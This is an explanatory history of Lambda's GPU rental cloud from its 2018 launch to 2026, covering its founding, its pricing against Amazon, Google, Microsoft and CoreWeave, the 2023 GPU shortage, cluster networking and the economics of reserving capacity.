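# Lambda's GPU Cloud from Its 2018 Launch to 2026

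## How a seller of GPU workstations began renting out GPUs

Lambda is a US company that rents out computers for artificial intelligence work. The brothers Stephen and Michael Balaban founded it in 2012, and for years it traded as Lambda Labs. It sold workstations and servers before it opened a small cloud service around 2018. By 2026 it held contracts worth billions of dollars with the chipmaker Nvidia, Microsoft and the AI developer Anthropic. The trade outlet BTW Media notes in its profile that the company is unrelated to AWS Lambda, an Amazon product for running short pieces of code.

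Lambda rents out time on GPUs. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip originally designed to draw video-game images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once. Training a neural network is also mostly simple arithmetic repeated across large grids of numbers, so GPUs suit both jobs. The usual unit of price is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU rented for one hour.

Customers usually rent GPUs as part of an instance, which is a virtual machine. It uses a share of a physical server but behaves like a separate computer, with one or more GPUs and its own processor cores, memory and disk space. In an on-demand rental, the customer pays by the hour and keeps the instance until they choose to stop. They can start one only if a machine is free, because a cloud company can offer only machines that it has already bought, installed and connected.

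The largest sellers of rented computing are the hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They built their clouds mainly for websites and databases and added GPUs later. Lambda is a neocloud, a newer type of company whose main business is renting out GPUs for AI. According to the investment firm Activant Capital, the three big clouds sell every size of virtual machine in every region, while a neocloud typically offers a handful of GPU server types, which keeps its overheads down and lets it operate on thinner margins. Microsoft also rents GPUs through neoclouds, and *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) estimates that it was spending about $200 million a month on them.

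### Face recognition, a photo app and an Amazon bill

Accounts of Lambda's founding differ by a year. Stephen Balaban, the elder brother, says in a 2026 interview with Investment Reports (*Stephen Balaban*) that he started Lambda in 2012 as a face and image recognition company. The trade publication The Next Platform, which interviewed both brothers in late 2020, gives the year as 2013. The earlier date looks more likely because the company's first product was a response to an event in June 2012.

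That month Facebook bought Face.com and shut down its face-recognition API, a service that other programs could call over the internet. According to *Lambda*, Lekhi's (2025) profile for the investment firm Contrary, the shutdown stranded more than 45,000 developers. Lambda was then building a contact-book app called HeadsUp, and it turned the app's image-recognition code into a replacement API. The new API returned results in Face.com's format, so developers could switch without rewriting much code. Within a year it had over 1,000 active developers and handled more than five million calls a month. It was free at first, and Stephen Balaban recalls adding a deep-learning consulting business "to stay alive".

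Dreamscope, released in 2015, pushed the company towards hardware. The brothers built a website and an iPhone app around a method researchers had just published for redrawing any photograph in the style of a given painting. They began with a single GPU server rented from Amazon. After a post on Reddit, the app became popular, and at one point 30,000 people a day were signing up. Every picture needed GPU time, so the Amazon bill grew with the number of users, and the company expected to run out of money in two or three months.

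Michael Balaban told The Next Platform that the bill had reached $40,000 a month, and that the brothers worked out they could build the same capacity themselves for $60,000. The payback period is the purchase price divided by the monthly saving:

60,000 / 40,000 = 1.5 months

A founder recalled these round numbers about five years later, and the calculation is incomplete. The company's Amazon bill fell by 95 percent, because the company kept using Amazon for the front end, the part of the service that users connect to. That makes the saving $38,000 a month and the payback period about 1.6 months, which barely changes the result.

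The more serious omissions are power, space and labour. Renting room in a commercial data centre was expensive, but a friend with a very large house and plenty of electricity let the brothers put the servers there, an arrangement few companies could make. The calculation also leaves out the hours they spent assembling and repairing machines. If all this had cost $10,000 a month at market rates (an invented figure, for illustration), the monthly saving would drop to $28,000 and the payback period would stretch to a little over two months, so buying would still be far cheaper.

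The more important assumption is that the machines would stay busy, because owning them is cheap per hour of use only if they are used for enough hours. A photo app that goes viral can also lose its users. If Dreamscope had lost half its traffic right after the purchase, the Amazon bill would have halved too, and the payback period would have doubled to about three months. If it had lost nearly all its traffic, the brothers would have owned $60,000 of idle hardware, whereas a renter could have stopped paying. Michael Balaban added that times and hardware had since changed, and that the company now took a slightly different view.

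### Selling the machines

By the end of 2016, the brothers had noticed that many other people working on AI were also using up their money on Amazon. They started selling servers online through Amazon's store and found it a better business than the app. Michael Balaban thought existing sellers of AI servers relied on salespeople who knew little about AI, while Lambda's founders had faced the customers' problems themselves.

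In 2017 the company released the Lambda Quad, an office workstation with several GPUs, and the Lambda Blade, a rack server. Lekhi describes them as among the first ready-to-use deep-learning machines for under $20,000. Universities were the early buyers. By late 2020 the founders counted 47 of the 50 best-endowed research universities in the US among their customers, along with Apple, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Department of Defense.

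Lambda did not disclose its results, but Stephen Balaban said in the 2020 interview that revenue had tripled two years running, from a base he did not give. He also said the company had been profitable since 2017, when Gradient Ventures, Google's AI investment fund, put money in. It had nearly 30 employees. The market was still small. Robert Brooks, Lambda's commercial chief, told the podcast The Deep View in 2026 that in 2018 and 2019 he had to talk customers into using GPUs at all.

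Lambda learned much of what it needed to know about renting out machines by selling them. A fast GPU is useless if its software is incompatible, and a server that does well in a short test may overheat during a week of training. Customers report these faults to the company that sold them the machines. According to BTW Media, Lambda began its practice of shipping tested combinations of parts and software during this period.

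The clearest product of that habit is Lambda Stack, which the company released in 2018. This package for Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, installs the main software for deep learning in one step. Researchers write their models in frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. These rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, which in turn relies on the driver, the software through which the operating system controls the chip. Developers build each release of a framework for particular versions of CUDA, and CUDA needs a recent enough driver. If the versions are incompatible, the model may not run at all, and finding the cause can take days. Lambda Stack supplies versions that work together, both on Lambda's machines and on some other makers'.

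Building hardware also shaped the founders' views on data centres. Michael Balaban argued that Amazon had designed its cloud around online shops, for which an hour's outage is very expensive, and so had bought a lot of backup equipment. A researcher whose training run takes three days can usually tolerate losing an hour. He also thought that AI machines could sit much closer together. He estimated that a typical cloud data centre could power and cool about 11 to 14 kilowatts of equipment per rack, and that chillers inside the racks could raise that to 50. Lambda's own Echelon, a ready-assembled rack of 40 GPUs introduced in 2020, needed up to 37 kilowatts, roughly three times the typical limit.

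When Lambda rents out a server instead of selling it, Lambda rather than the buyer bears the risk that the server will sit idle. Lambda had faced the same problem with Dreamscope, but there the traffic was its own rather than its customers'. The company ran both businesses for years and only stopped selling workstations and servers in August 2025.

### The first instances

According to The Next Platform, Lambda formally announced its GPU cloud in 2018 after running cloud-like infrastructure for years. Lekhi gives the same year, but neither source names a month. The service was certainly on offer in 2019, when the exhibitor list for SC19, that year's supercomputing conference, included "Lambda GPU Cloud Service" alongside the company's servers and workstations.

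The oldest instance with a known price had four GPUs of Nvidia's Pascal generation, a 2016 design, and cost $1.50 an hour. When Lambda announced a successor, it conceded that the Pascal instance's "achilles heel" had been its lack of up-to-date preinstalled frameworks and drivers, and that it had been unable, for reasons it did not give, to fix this on the older instances. The flaw was awkward for a company that was making its name with well-matched software. A customer who wanted a current version of PyTorch might have spent the first paid hours updating frameworks and drivers, the chore that Lambda Stack was meant to eliminate.

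Lambda's *Cutting the cost of deep learning*, a post from 2020, introduced the next, more powerful instance, which had eight V100s and rented for $4.40 an hour. The V100 was an Nvidia data-centre chip, one generation after Pascal. Lambda linked the release to the pandemic, which had sent researchers home, away from the machines in their offices and laboratories. The company reported a massive increase in people looking for affordable GPUs. This time the latest versions of CUDA, PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras (another framework) came preinstalled.

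Lambda also stressed that this was "not a spot instance". A spot instance is spare capacity that many clouds rent out at a discount but can take back with little notice. A training program interrupted this way loses its work unless it was written to save its progress regularly and resume from the last save. Lambda's customers got a low price and could still keep an instance until they ended it themselves.

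Lambda added a smaller machine with one, two or four Quadro RTX 6000s later in 2020, judging by the software versions it shipped with. Quadro was Nvidia's line of cards for professional workstations, so Lambda was now renting out a kind of part familiar to workstation makers. Each card had 24 gigabytes of memory, which limits how large a model it can hold. The one-GPU version had six virtual processor cores, 46 gigabytes of main memory and 685 gigabytes of fast local storage, and the larger versions scaled up in proportion. Users had asked for more choice in the number of GPUs, and for the fast storage and ample memory they liked on the V100 machine.

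Lambda advertised the new instances as cheaper. They lowered the minimum hourly price from $1.50 to 75 cents, but not the price per GPU.

| Instance | GPUs | Price per hour | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 4 | $1.50 | $0.375 |
| V100 | 8 | $4.40 | $0.55 |
| Quadro RTX 6000 | 1, 2 or 4 | $0.75, $1.50 or $3.00 | $0.75 |

Four of the newer GPUs cost twice as much as four of the old ones, but they also had current software. A single RTX 6000 cost 75 cents an hour, while the eight-GPU V100 machine cost $4.40, or 55 cents per GPU, although Lambda's own tests suggested that the V100 was faster for this work. Customers were paying extra to be able to rent just one GPU. For a student trying out an idea, one GPU for 75 cents was a better offer than eight for $4.40.

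At the end of 2020, the cloud ran from sites in California and Texas. The founders expected customers to develop models on their own machines and use the cloud when they needed more computing power, so that each business would bring customers to the other.

### The 2021 financing

In July 2021 Lambda announced that it had raised $24.5 million. It raised $15 million by selling shares in a Series A round, and the other $9.5 million was a debt facility from Silicon Valley Bank, which let Lambda borrow up to that amount. The investors included Gradient Ventures, the venture fund 1517, Bloomberg Beta and Razer, a maker of gaming hardware and the only newcomer among the main backers. Lambda planned to hire cloud and software engineers, buy equipment for the cloud and finance the day-to-day needs of the hardware business.

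A rough calculation from Lambda's own prices shows why a profitable company would want outside money to rent out GPUs. The founders put the price of an Echelon rack with 40 V100s at about $650,000, or $16,250 per GPU. A V100 rented out at 55 cents an hour, every hour of the year, would bring in about $4,800 a year. At that rate, it would take nearly three and a half years to earn back its share of the rack's price, before any spending on power, space or staff. The $16,250 figure overstates Lambda's own cost, since Lambda paid less for its machines than it charged customers, and a single rented server doesn't need all the networking in an Echelon. But even at the price of the cheaper $500,000 version of the rack, it would take more than two and a half years.

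The brothers had saved money quickly, in the six weeks of the Dreamscope calculation, because Amazon's prices were high compared with the cost of the hardware. When Lambda rented out GPUs at low prices, it had to pay for each machine at the start and collect the rent over years, while Nvidia brought out faster chips. Shareholders can wait for such returns, but a bank expects its interest on schedule, whether or not anyone is renting the GPUs.

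## Lambda's hourly prices against those of the large clouds

A low price per GPU-hour was the main thing Lambda advertised when it began renting out GPUs, but what a customer wants is finished work, such as a trained model. The price of that work depends on the whole bill:

price per unit of work = (GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour + storage + data transfer) / work done

A faster chip can cost less per job even at a higher hourly price. In October 2026, Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* listed the B200, a recent Nvidia chip, at $6.69 an hour and the older H100 at $3.99, both in eight-GPU machines. The B200 costs less for any job it finishes at least 1.7 times as fast as the H100. Idle time raises the cost of useful work, because the customer keeps paying while the GPUs wait for data from a slow disk or for other machines on a slow network. If an H100 at $3.99 does useful work only three quarters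 of the time, each useful hour costs $5.32.

Storage can add substantially to a customer's bill. In 2024 Lambda charged 20 cents per gigabyte per month, according to its price page, *Train & fine-tune models on a GPU cloud built for AI workloads*. At that rate, storing ten terabytes of training data cost $2,000 a month. This added about 10 percent to the bill of a customer who ran eight H100s all month, but over 70 percent to the bill of one who ran them for 100 hours. Many clouds also charge for moving data out, but Lambda and CoreWeave, a larger neocloud, do not.

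### Lambda's benchmarks and its edited prices

In a 2020 post, Lambda compared the performance of its eight-V100 machine with that of a large cloud's eight-V100 machine. It ran the same image, language, translation, speech and recommendation models on both and averaged the results. Lambda's machine reached 99.9 percent of the rival's performance. Lambda did not name the rival, but the price it quoted, $24.48 an hour, is the one Amazon had introduced in October 2017 (Feldman, 2017, *Amazon is First Cloud Provider to Launch V100 GPU Instances*).

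The post now gives Lambda's own price as $4.40 an hour. That is 82 percent less than $24.48 and would give 5.6 times the compute per dollar, yet Lambda claimed only "51% less" and "just over 2x". An old index page of Lambda's blog shows the post's opening line, dated 13 May 2020, with a price of $12.00 an hour, which is 51 percent less than $24.48 and gives 2.04 times the compute per dollar. Lambda almost certainly cut the price later and changed the figure in the post without redoing the percentages.

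Lambda's launch price was $1.50 per GPU-hour, which it had cut to 55 cents by 2024. At the launch price, a V100 rented out every hour of the year brings in about $13,100, enough to earn back its $16,250 share of an Echelon rack in 15 months. At 55 cents, earning that back takes nearly three and a half years.

The RTX 6000 post has a similar problem. Lambda measured four of these cards at about 80 percent of the speed of Amazon's four-V100 machine, and put their price at roughly 40 percent of Amazon's. But the post lists $3.00 against $12.24, which is 25 percent. A price cut is again the likely explanation. Slashdot's *Lambda GPU Cloud*, an undated directory entry, gives a starting price of $1.25 an hour. Four GPUs at that rate would cost $5.00, or 41 percent of Amazon's price, and would match the post's claim of about twice the performance per dollar. The evidence is weaker than for the V100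 because the entry does not specify which GPU cost $1.25. If it was the RTX 6000, Lambda may not have charged extra at first for renting a single GPU.

The same post also claims "roughly 4x the performance per dollar". The correct figure at $3.00 is 3.3. Dividing $12.24 by $3.00 gives 4.1, so whoever updated that sentence may have compared only the prices, without accounting for Lambda's slower machine.

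Lambda chose the models and settings for all these tests. That matters little for the V100 test, because both machines held eight V100s and should have run at similar speeds. The test mainly shows that nothing else in Lambda's machine slowed the GPUs. A seller has more scope to favor its own product when the chips differ. When Lambda compared a later card, the RTX A6000, with Amazon's V100s, it trained only with 32-bit numbers. The V100 has special circuits for lower-precision arithmetic, which raise its peak from 15.7 to 125 trillion operations a second, according to Feldman's figures. Customers who trained in 16 bits therefore couldn't rely on Lambda's result.

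Benchmark settings also affect the results. In a footnote to the V100 post, Lambda reported that one model ran 20 percent faster when each GPU processed 32 images at a time instead of 88. These comparisons also did not cover how several machines work together, how often machines fail, or how long a customer waits to get one.

### From the A100 to the B200

In 2022 a Lambda employee, mitesh, offered the A100, the V100's successor, to members of a deep-learning forum for $1.10 per GPU per hour. The post, *Lambda GPU Cloud for Deep Learning (A100s at $1.10/GPU/hr)*, described Lambda as 10 to 70 percent cheaper than other public clouds, depending on whether the comparison was with spot or on-demand prices. Amazon had introduced its eight-A100 machine at $32.77 an hour, or $4.10 per GPU, according to TechRadar's *AWS unveils new Nvidia-powered GPU cloud instances*. Lambda's price was 73 percent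 lower than that.

Lambda expected to add the H100 in early 2023, a year when the chip was in short supply. By 2024 it charged $2.49 an hour for a single H100 on a plug-in card and $3.49 for each H100 in an eight-GPU machine with fast direct links between the chips. By October 2025 the eight-GPU machine's price had fallen to $2.99 per GPU, and a B200 cost $4.99. Both prices held until at least January 2026. Lambda then raised its prices by about a third, in July at the latest, according to *All Lambda Plans & Pricing* from the price tracker CostBench.

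| Lambda's price per GPU-hour | Earliest known | 2024 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | $1.50 (2020) | $0.55 | – | $0.79 |
| A100, 40 GB | $1.10 (2022) | $1.29 | $1.29 | $1.99 |
| H100, in eight-GPU machine | $3.49 (2024) | $3.49 | $2.99 | $3.99 |
| B200, in eight-GPU machine | $4.99 (2025) | – | $4.99 | $6.69 |

Old chips became more expensive along with new ones. In 2026, the nine-year-old V100 cost 44 percent more than in 2024, and the A100 cost 54 percent more. Scarcity is the likely cause, since SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes on-demand capacity as sold out across all GPU types in early 2026.

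### Prices in late 2026

No date has a published price from every company, and Lambda's and CoreWeave's lists are seven weeks apart. The most useful list for AWS, Amazon's cloud division, is its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. A Capacity Block is a prepaid reservation, which lasts from one day to several weeks according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. One practitioner complained in a comment quoted by InfoQ (2026) that on-demand machines of this kind are rarely available. Google's H100 price comes from a third-party calculator, Holori's *a3-highgpu-8g*, and Microsoft's comes from Lekhi's 2025 profile.

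| Seller and terms | Source and date | A100, 80 GB | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda, on-demand | Lambda, October 2026 | $2.79 | $3.99 | $6.69 |
| Lambda, 16-GPU cluster | Lambda, October 2026 | – | $6.16 | $9.86 |
| CoreWeave, on-demand | CoreWeave, December 2026 | $4.24 | $8.07 | $14.38 |
| CoreWeave, spot | CoreWeave, December 2026 | $1.38 | $2.78 | $5.01 |
| Amazon, prepaid block in the US | AWS, August 2026 | $2.21 | $5.19 | $12.36 |
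| Google, on-demand | Holori, January 2026 | – | $11.06 | – |
| Microsoft | Lekhi, October 2025 | – | $6.98 | – |

The Microsoft figure is the least reliable. Lekhi also put CoreWeave's H100 at about $3 an hour, but CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing* listed it at $6.16 two months later. Amazon's prices were due for an update in October.

Lambda is clearly cheaper for a single machine with recent chips. Its H100 costs about half as much as CoreWeave's and 23 percent less than Amazon's, and its B200 costs 46 percent less than Amazon's. Amazon's H100 machine would be better value only if Lambda's did less than 77 percent as much work per hour. For the older A100, Lambda charges 26 percent more than Amazon.

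The comparison also changes for customers who need several machines on a fast network, which Lambda rents as 1-Click Clusters for two weeks or longer. In a 16-GPU cluster, each H100 costs $6.16 an hour, 19 percent more than in an Amazon block, and with 256 GPUs the price falls only to $5.54. Lambda's B200 clusters are still cheaper than Amazon's blocks, by about 20 percent for 16 GPUs. CoreWeave's ordinary H100 and B200 machines come with InfiniBand, a fast network for linking servers, so Lambda's clusters are the fairer comparison. This reduces Lambda's price advantage on the H100 from 51 to 24 percent.

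### Testing "Save over 68%"

In 2024 Lambda advertised on its price page that customers would "Save over 68%" on their cloud bill, and on a sign-up page it named the rivals as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Lambda did not explain how it calculated the figure, but it was likely based on the A100. Eight of them cost $10.32 an hour at Lambda, 68.5 percent less than Amazon's $32.77. The claim also fits Google's H100 price, if that price was the same in 2024 as in January 2026. It does not fit Microsoft's, because Lambda's H100 price of $3.49 was only half off Microsoft's $6.98. The claim was fair for some on-demand prices, but Lambda advertised it as if it applied to all comparisons.

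Lambda's price advantage over Amazon soon narrowed. In June 2025 Amazon cut the on-demand price of its A100 machines by up to 33 percent and of its main H100 machine by up to 45 percent, as AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances accelerated by NVIDIA* (2025) announced. A full 33 percent cut would have lowered the price of eight A100s to about $22 an hour and Lambda's saving to 53 percent. By October 2026 Lambda's own price increase had reduced the saving to about 27 percent, assuming Amazon's on-demand price had not changed. A customer willing to prepay could get the same eight GPUs from Amazon for $11.80 an hour, against Lambda's $15.92.

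Discounts narrow the gap further. According to Holori's *AWS p6-b200.48xlarge Price*, a three-year commitment in April 2026 cut the price of Amazon's B200 by 57 percent to $6.15 an hour, less than Lambda now charges on demand. Lambda also gives discounts for long commitments, however, so the two prices aren't directly comparable. Google also offers lower prices to customers who can wait for a machine to become available. For them, Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* has listed the 80 GB A100 at $2.40 an hour, which is below Lambda's current price.

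Amazon has since raised the price of its prepaid blocks, by about 15 percent in January 2026 and, according to Converge Digest, by roughly another 20 percent in July. InfoQ points out that large customers with negotiated discounts also paid more, because those discounts are usually a percentage of the public price.

### Why Lambda charges less, and what customers give up

Activant attributed neoclouds' low prices to a short list of server types, low overheads and thin margins. Selling is also simpler, because Lambda publishes its prices and customers can start a machine from a web page without negotiating a contract. Amazon's GPU prices help pay for the hundreds of other services it has to maintain.

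Being a specialist can't fully explain Lambda's low prices, because CoreWeave is also a specialist and its on-demand prices are about twice Lambda's. CoreWeave presents on-demand rental as an extra for customers who don't want a long commitment, and its spot price for an H100 is 66 percent lower than its on-demand price. It may charge a lot for letting customers leave at any time. Lambda built its cloud around researchers who rent by the hour, and seems to have deliberately kept the hourly price low.

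In return, customers got a more basic service. In 2022 mitesh wrote that programs could not start or stop machines automatically, permanent storage was still in testing, and users could not pause an instance. Someone who stopped for the night had to keep paying or shut the machine down and set it up again the next day. Lambda later let programs start and stop machines and added storage, which it charged for. One customer complained on Slashdot in 2024 that Lambda had started billing for previously free storage and had refused a refund even though the account had been unused for months.

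The drug-discovery company Iambic Therapeutics trained its models on Lambda and ran the finished ones on Amazon. One of its machine-learning leaders told Asplund, in *Lambda customer at Iambic Therapeutics on GPU infrastructure choices for ML training*, that it spent $500,000 to $1 million a month at Lambda and usually $50,000 to $100,000 a month at Amazon. Neoclouds such as Lambda could be half the price of the large clouds, at about $2 rather than $4 for an H100-hour. When Iambic compared offers for training in late 2023, Lambda and CoreWeave also agreed to build a fast enough network between the GPUs, which Amazon and Oracle could not provide.

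Iambic paid what the interviewee called "the AWS tax" to run its finished models. Users expect an immediate answer, so the company wanted storage that never lost data and a small GPU that would start whenever needed. Lambda could not guarantee that on its on-demand cloud. Iambic had used the on-demand cloud little, and the interviewee remembered that "there were always GPU limitations".

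## Scarce GPUs and the choice between on-demand and reserved capacity

Lambda's low hourly prices are useful only to customers who can find an available machine. On-demand GPU prices react more slowly to shortages than prices in most markets. SemiAnalysis explains that providers usually set a price and keep it for long periods, so the number of machines in use changes from day to day instead. Between October 2025 and late January 2026, the market price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 to over $2 per GPU-hour, while Lambda's on-demand price stayed at $2.99. When a provider keeps its price too low for the demand, its machines fill up and other customers have to wait.

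### The 2023 shortage

In March 2023, Lambda announced that it would offer H100s on demand from early April. When the first ones arrived, the company warned, "Capacity is limited, with more coming soon."

Older chips were hard to get too. That spring a user of Lambda's forum wrote in *How common is it for Cloud Lambda to be out of capacity* (2023) that everything had been unavailable for a while. The user guessed that researchers were keeping their machines until the 17 May deadline of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. This would have made financial sense, because keeping eight A100s idle for 12 hours cost only about $106 at Lambda's 2022 price and guaranteed a machine just before the deadline. It would also have made the shortage worse for other customers.

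Users were still reporting shortages in October. In *Lambda Labs is out of capacity for all instances*, a thread that the forum's index dates to 18 October 2023, one user reported that Lambda had had no instances available for two or three days. Another had been checking for about two weeks without finding one, and remembered being able to start any number of them six months earlier. This recollection is hard to reconcile with the spring thread, so availability may have varied a lot from week to week. The only advice in the thread was to keep trying, either by hand or with a program. A few forum posts can't establish how often Lambda was sold out, but they suggest that some customers waited for days or weeks.

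The large clouds were also short of GPUs. In IT Brew's *Major cloud providers can't keep up with demand for AI hardware* (2023), the head of the AI software firm MosaicML said the wait for the large clouds' servers was months long. An engineer at the venture firm Root Ventures said new customers could get access only by paying in advance. Some startups turned to Lambda and other small clouds, but Stephen Balaban said in *Generative AI demand is overwhelming cloud servers* that these clouds were also struggling to meet demand.

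Balaban later told Investment Reports that the bottleneck in 2023 was at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. TSMC didn't have enough capacity for the packaging step that joins a GPU to its memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* predicted that the H100 would stay sold out until early 2024, even though Nvidia was preparing to ship more than 400,000 per quarter. TSMC expected to double its packaging capacity by the end of 2024, according to *GPU Shortage Intensifies*, which also quotes an Nvidia executive playing down the shortage.

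Clay Pascal's *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), which draws on conversations with executives at GPU clouds, reports that in August 2023 Microsoft and Google had effectively no capacity left for customers who wanted hundreds or thousands of H100s, and Amazon had almost none. A startup that ordered 5,000 might get 2,000 to 4,000 after four or five months and the rest by the sixth month. Customers of clouds such as Lambda and CoreWeave were signing three-year contracts worth $10 million to $50 million, mostly to train language models. Lambda was then advertising reserved H100 clusters at $1.89 per GPU-hour. At that price, $10 million would rent about 200 GPUs for three years, and $50 million would rent about 1,000.

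Nvidia decided how many chips each cloud could buy. According to Clay Pascal, it might raise a cloud's allocation if the cloud brought in a customer Nvidia liked, such as a famous company or a promising startup. Paying more up front also helped. Some smaller clouds did very well under this system. CoreWeave, in which Nvidia had invested, had more H100s than Google's cloud. One explanation is that Nvidia preferred not to supply clouds that were developing rival AI chips, though Pascal labels part of this as speculation.

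Much less is known about Lambda's share. Lekhi writes that Lambda's partnership with Nvidia gave it priority during shortages, but does not say how many chips Lambda received. Lekhi dates Nvidia's direct investment in Lambda to February 2025, well after the 2023 shortage. Even if Lambda got priority, this may not have helped people renting by the hour, because chips that Nvidia supplied for a particular customer would not have gone into the on-demand pool.

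Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them* describes how the shortage later eased enough for some buyers to resell their H100s. Companies training large language models still faced delays of several months because they needed so many GPUs in one place.

### Why large models need a cluster

Training a large model on a single GPU would take far too long, so developers divide the work among many. In a common method, each GPU holds a copy of the model, processes a different part of the data, and calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, should change. The GPUs then exchange and average their results before starting the next step. A training run can repeat this many thousands of times, and if the network is slow, the GPUs spend much of the run waiting.

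Suppose 64 GPUs in eight servers are training a model with 7 billion parameters, and each step takes one second of calculation (invented figures, for illustration). At two bytes per parameter, the results of each step come to 14 gigabytes, and with a standard averaging method each server has to send about 25 gigabytes. InfiniBand can carry 3.2 terabits a second to and from each server, so the exchange takes about 0.06 seconds and the GPUs are busy 94 percent of the time. On a network of 100 gigabits a second, the exchange takes about two seconds and the GPUs are busy only a third of the time. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, an hour of actual calculation would cost $2.55 on the fast network and about $7.10 on the slow one. In practice the difference is often smaller, because training software can start sending some results while the GPUs are still calculating others.

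Networks with the same rated speed can also perform differently. Clay Pascal estimates that Oracle's Ethernet network, at the same 3.2 terabits a second, may have been 15 to 20 percent slower than InfiniBand for training large language models.

In July 2025 Lambda announced support for SHARP, an Nvidia technology that does part of the averaging inside the network's switches, so GPUs have less data to exchange. Lekhi reports that bandwidth rose by 45 to 63 percent in Lambda's own tests on clusters of 16 to about 1,500 GPUs. Training speeds up by less, because only the exchange gets faster. If the exchange takes up a fifth of each step, 50 percent more bandwidth shortens the step by about 7 percent. In Nvidia's own tests, BERT, an older language model, trained 17 percent faster. Lambda doesn't charge extra for SHARP, but customers have to adapt their training code.

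### Instances, 1-Click Clusters and private cloud

In 2023 a Lambda customer who needed more than one eight-GPU machine on a fast network had to reserve a cluster of at least 64 H100s. In July 2024 Lambda introduced 1-Click Clusters, which had 16 to 512 H100s joined by InfiniBand and allowed shorter reservations, starting at two weeks. Lambda argued that AI teams rarely need a cluster all year, since they might spend a few weeks running experiments on hundreds of GPUs and then a few more studying the results.

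Lambda also offers a private cloud, a cluster set aside for one customer, usually for several years. It can be cut off from outside networks for security. In late 2024, Lambda's *NVIDIA H100 GPUs* advertised private clouds of up to 32,000 GPUs.

| | Single instance | 1-Click Cluster | Private cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1 to 8 | 16 to 2,000 or more | 64 to 32,000 (in 2024) |
| Rental period | No minimum | Two weeks or longer | Usually several years |
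| How customers get one | First come, first served | By reservation | By negotiated contract |
| H100 price per hour, October 2026 | $3.29 to $4.29 | $5.54 to $6.16 for up to a year | Not published |

By October 2025, customers could rent 1-Click Clusters of up to 2,040 GPUs and could choose B200s, which are part of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. Lambda had deployed its first B200 clusters in Columbus that June, and it also rents B200s in single instances. By September 2025, Lambda had some GB300 NVL72s, racks of 72 linked Blackwell GPUs, running in Mountain View, but its price list doesn't include them.

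When Nanos, Nishball and Patel reviewed Lambda for SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* in about late 2025, they had to wait for approval to get a cluster. Login keys didn't work at first, and the servers didn't share users' files by default. Once the reviewers had fixed these problems, the network and the GPUs performed as well as they should. They rated Lambda "silver", below their gold and platinum grades, and had heard more customer complaints about it than about any other provider. In October 2026 Lambda still described the clusters as "self-serve", but every price had a button next to it for contacting the sales team.

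### When a reservation pays off

In October 2025 Lambda's H100 clusters cost as little as $2.40 per GPU-hour for short rentals and $1.85 for a year or more, according to Lekhi. For 64 GPUs, the bills would have been:

two weeks: 64 × 336 hours × $2.40 = about $51,600

one year: 64 × 8,760 hours × $1.85 = about $1.04 million

The reservation is cheaper only if the customer would otherwise rent the same cluster for more than 77 percent of the year (1.85 / 2.40), or about 40 weeks. A team that alternated between three weeks of training and three weeks of analysis would have saved money by renting for short periods.

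B200s cost $3.79 on demand and $3.49 reserved, so a reservation saved money only for customers who used the chip more than 92 percent of the time, or about 48 weeks a year. Lambda may have seen little need to discount its newest chip heavily.

This calculation assumes that short rentals will stay available at the same price. A year later, Lambda was charging $5.85 per GPU-hour for short rentals of 64 H100s, which brings the two-week bill to about $125,800. Anyone who had locked in $1.85 was then paying less than a third of the new price. If prices had fallen instead, the customer would have been stuck with the old rate.

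Lambda no longer publishes a one-year price, so today's break-even point is uncertain. If Lambda still gives the same percentage discount as in 2025, a year costs about $4.51 per GPU-hour and the break-even point is still 77 percent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an average of $2.74 for neocloud deals in mid-October. If Lambda charged that rate, a year of 64 H100s would cost about $1.54 million and pay off if they were used for more than 47 percent of the year, or about 24 weeks. But Lambda might not offer that rate, and the deals in the index may have run for different periods.

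SemiAnalysis had heard of customers who divided up their clusters and sublet the parts they weren't using. If the customer in the 2025 example could sublet its idle H100s for $1.20 an hour, the break-even point would drop from 77 to 54 percent.

The relative prices of Lambda's own products have changed too. In 2025 an H100 cost $2.40 in a short-term cluster and $2.99 in an on-demand machine. In October 2026 an H100 in a short-term cluster cost at least 39 percent more than one in an on-demand machine. Customers used to get a discount for committing to a few weeks, but now they pay extra for a fast network and guaranteed access to the GPUs.

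### Iambic and other customers

Iambic, the drug-discovery company that trained on Lambda and ran its finished models on Amazon, usually signed up for 18 months or longer because its training runs needed identical GPUs, a fast network and a fixed schedule. Its machine-learning leader told Asplund that Lambda and CoreWeave were the only bidders that could supply such a network in late 2023, and that they were otherwise very similar, so Iambic chose Lambda because it was slightly cheaper. Iambic spent $500,000 to $1 million a month there, enough to rent roughly 340 to 680 H100s at about $2 an hour each.

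Even for reserved capacity, Iambic waited about six months for one cluster and about three for a later one, and had to plan its research around the arrival dates. Once a cluster was running, Iambic had its GPUs around the clock. Demand from Iambic's users was much less predictable. The monthly Amazon bill could reach $300,000, at least three times the usual amount, so reserving enough GPUs for the busiest month would have left many idle in other months. Iambic had considered running finished models on its Lambda cluster too, but never got that working.

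Few other startups have described their use of Lambda in such detail. The voice-AI company PlayHT trained models on 1-Click Clusters, and its co-founder Mahmoud Felfel praised their stability and Lambda's support. His comments are good evidence that PlayHT used the product, but they come from Lambda's launch announcement, where the company was unlikely to quote an unhappy customer. Lambda was not on Clay Pascal's August 2023 list of the clouds used by nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere.

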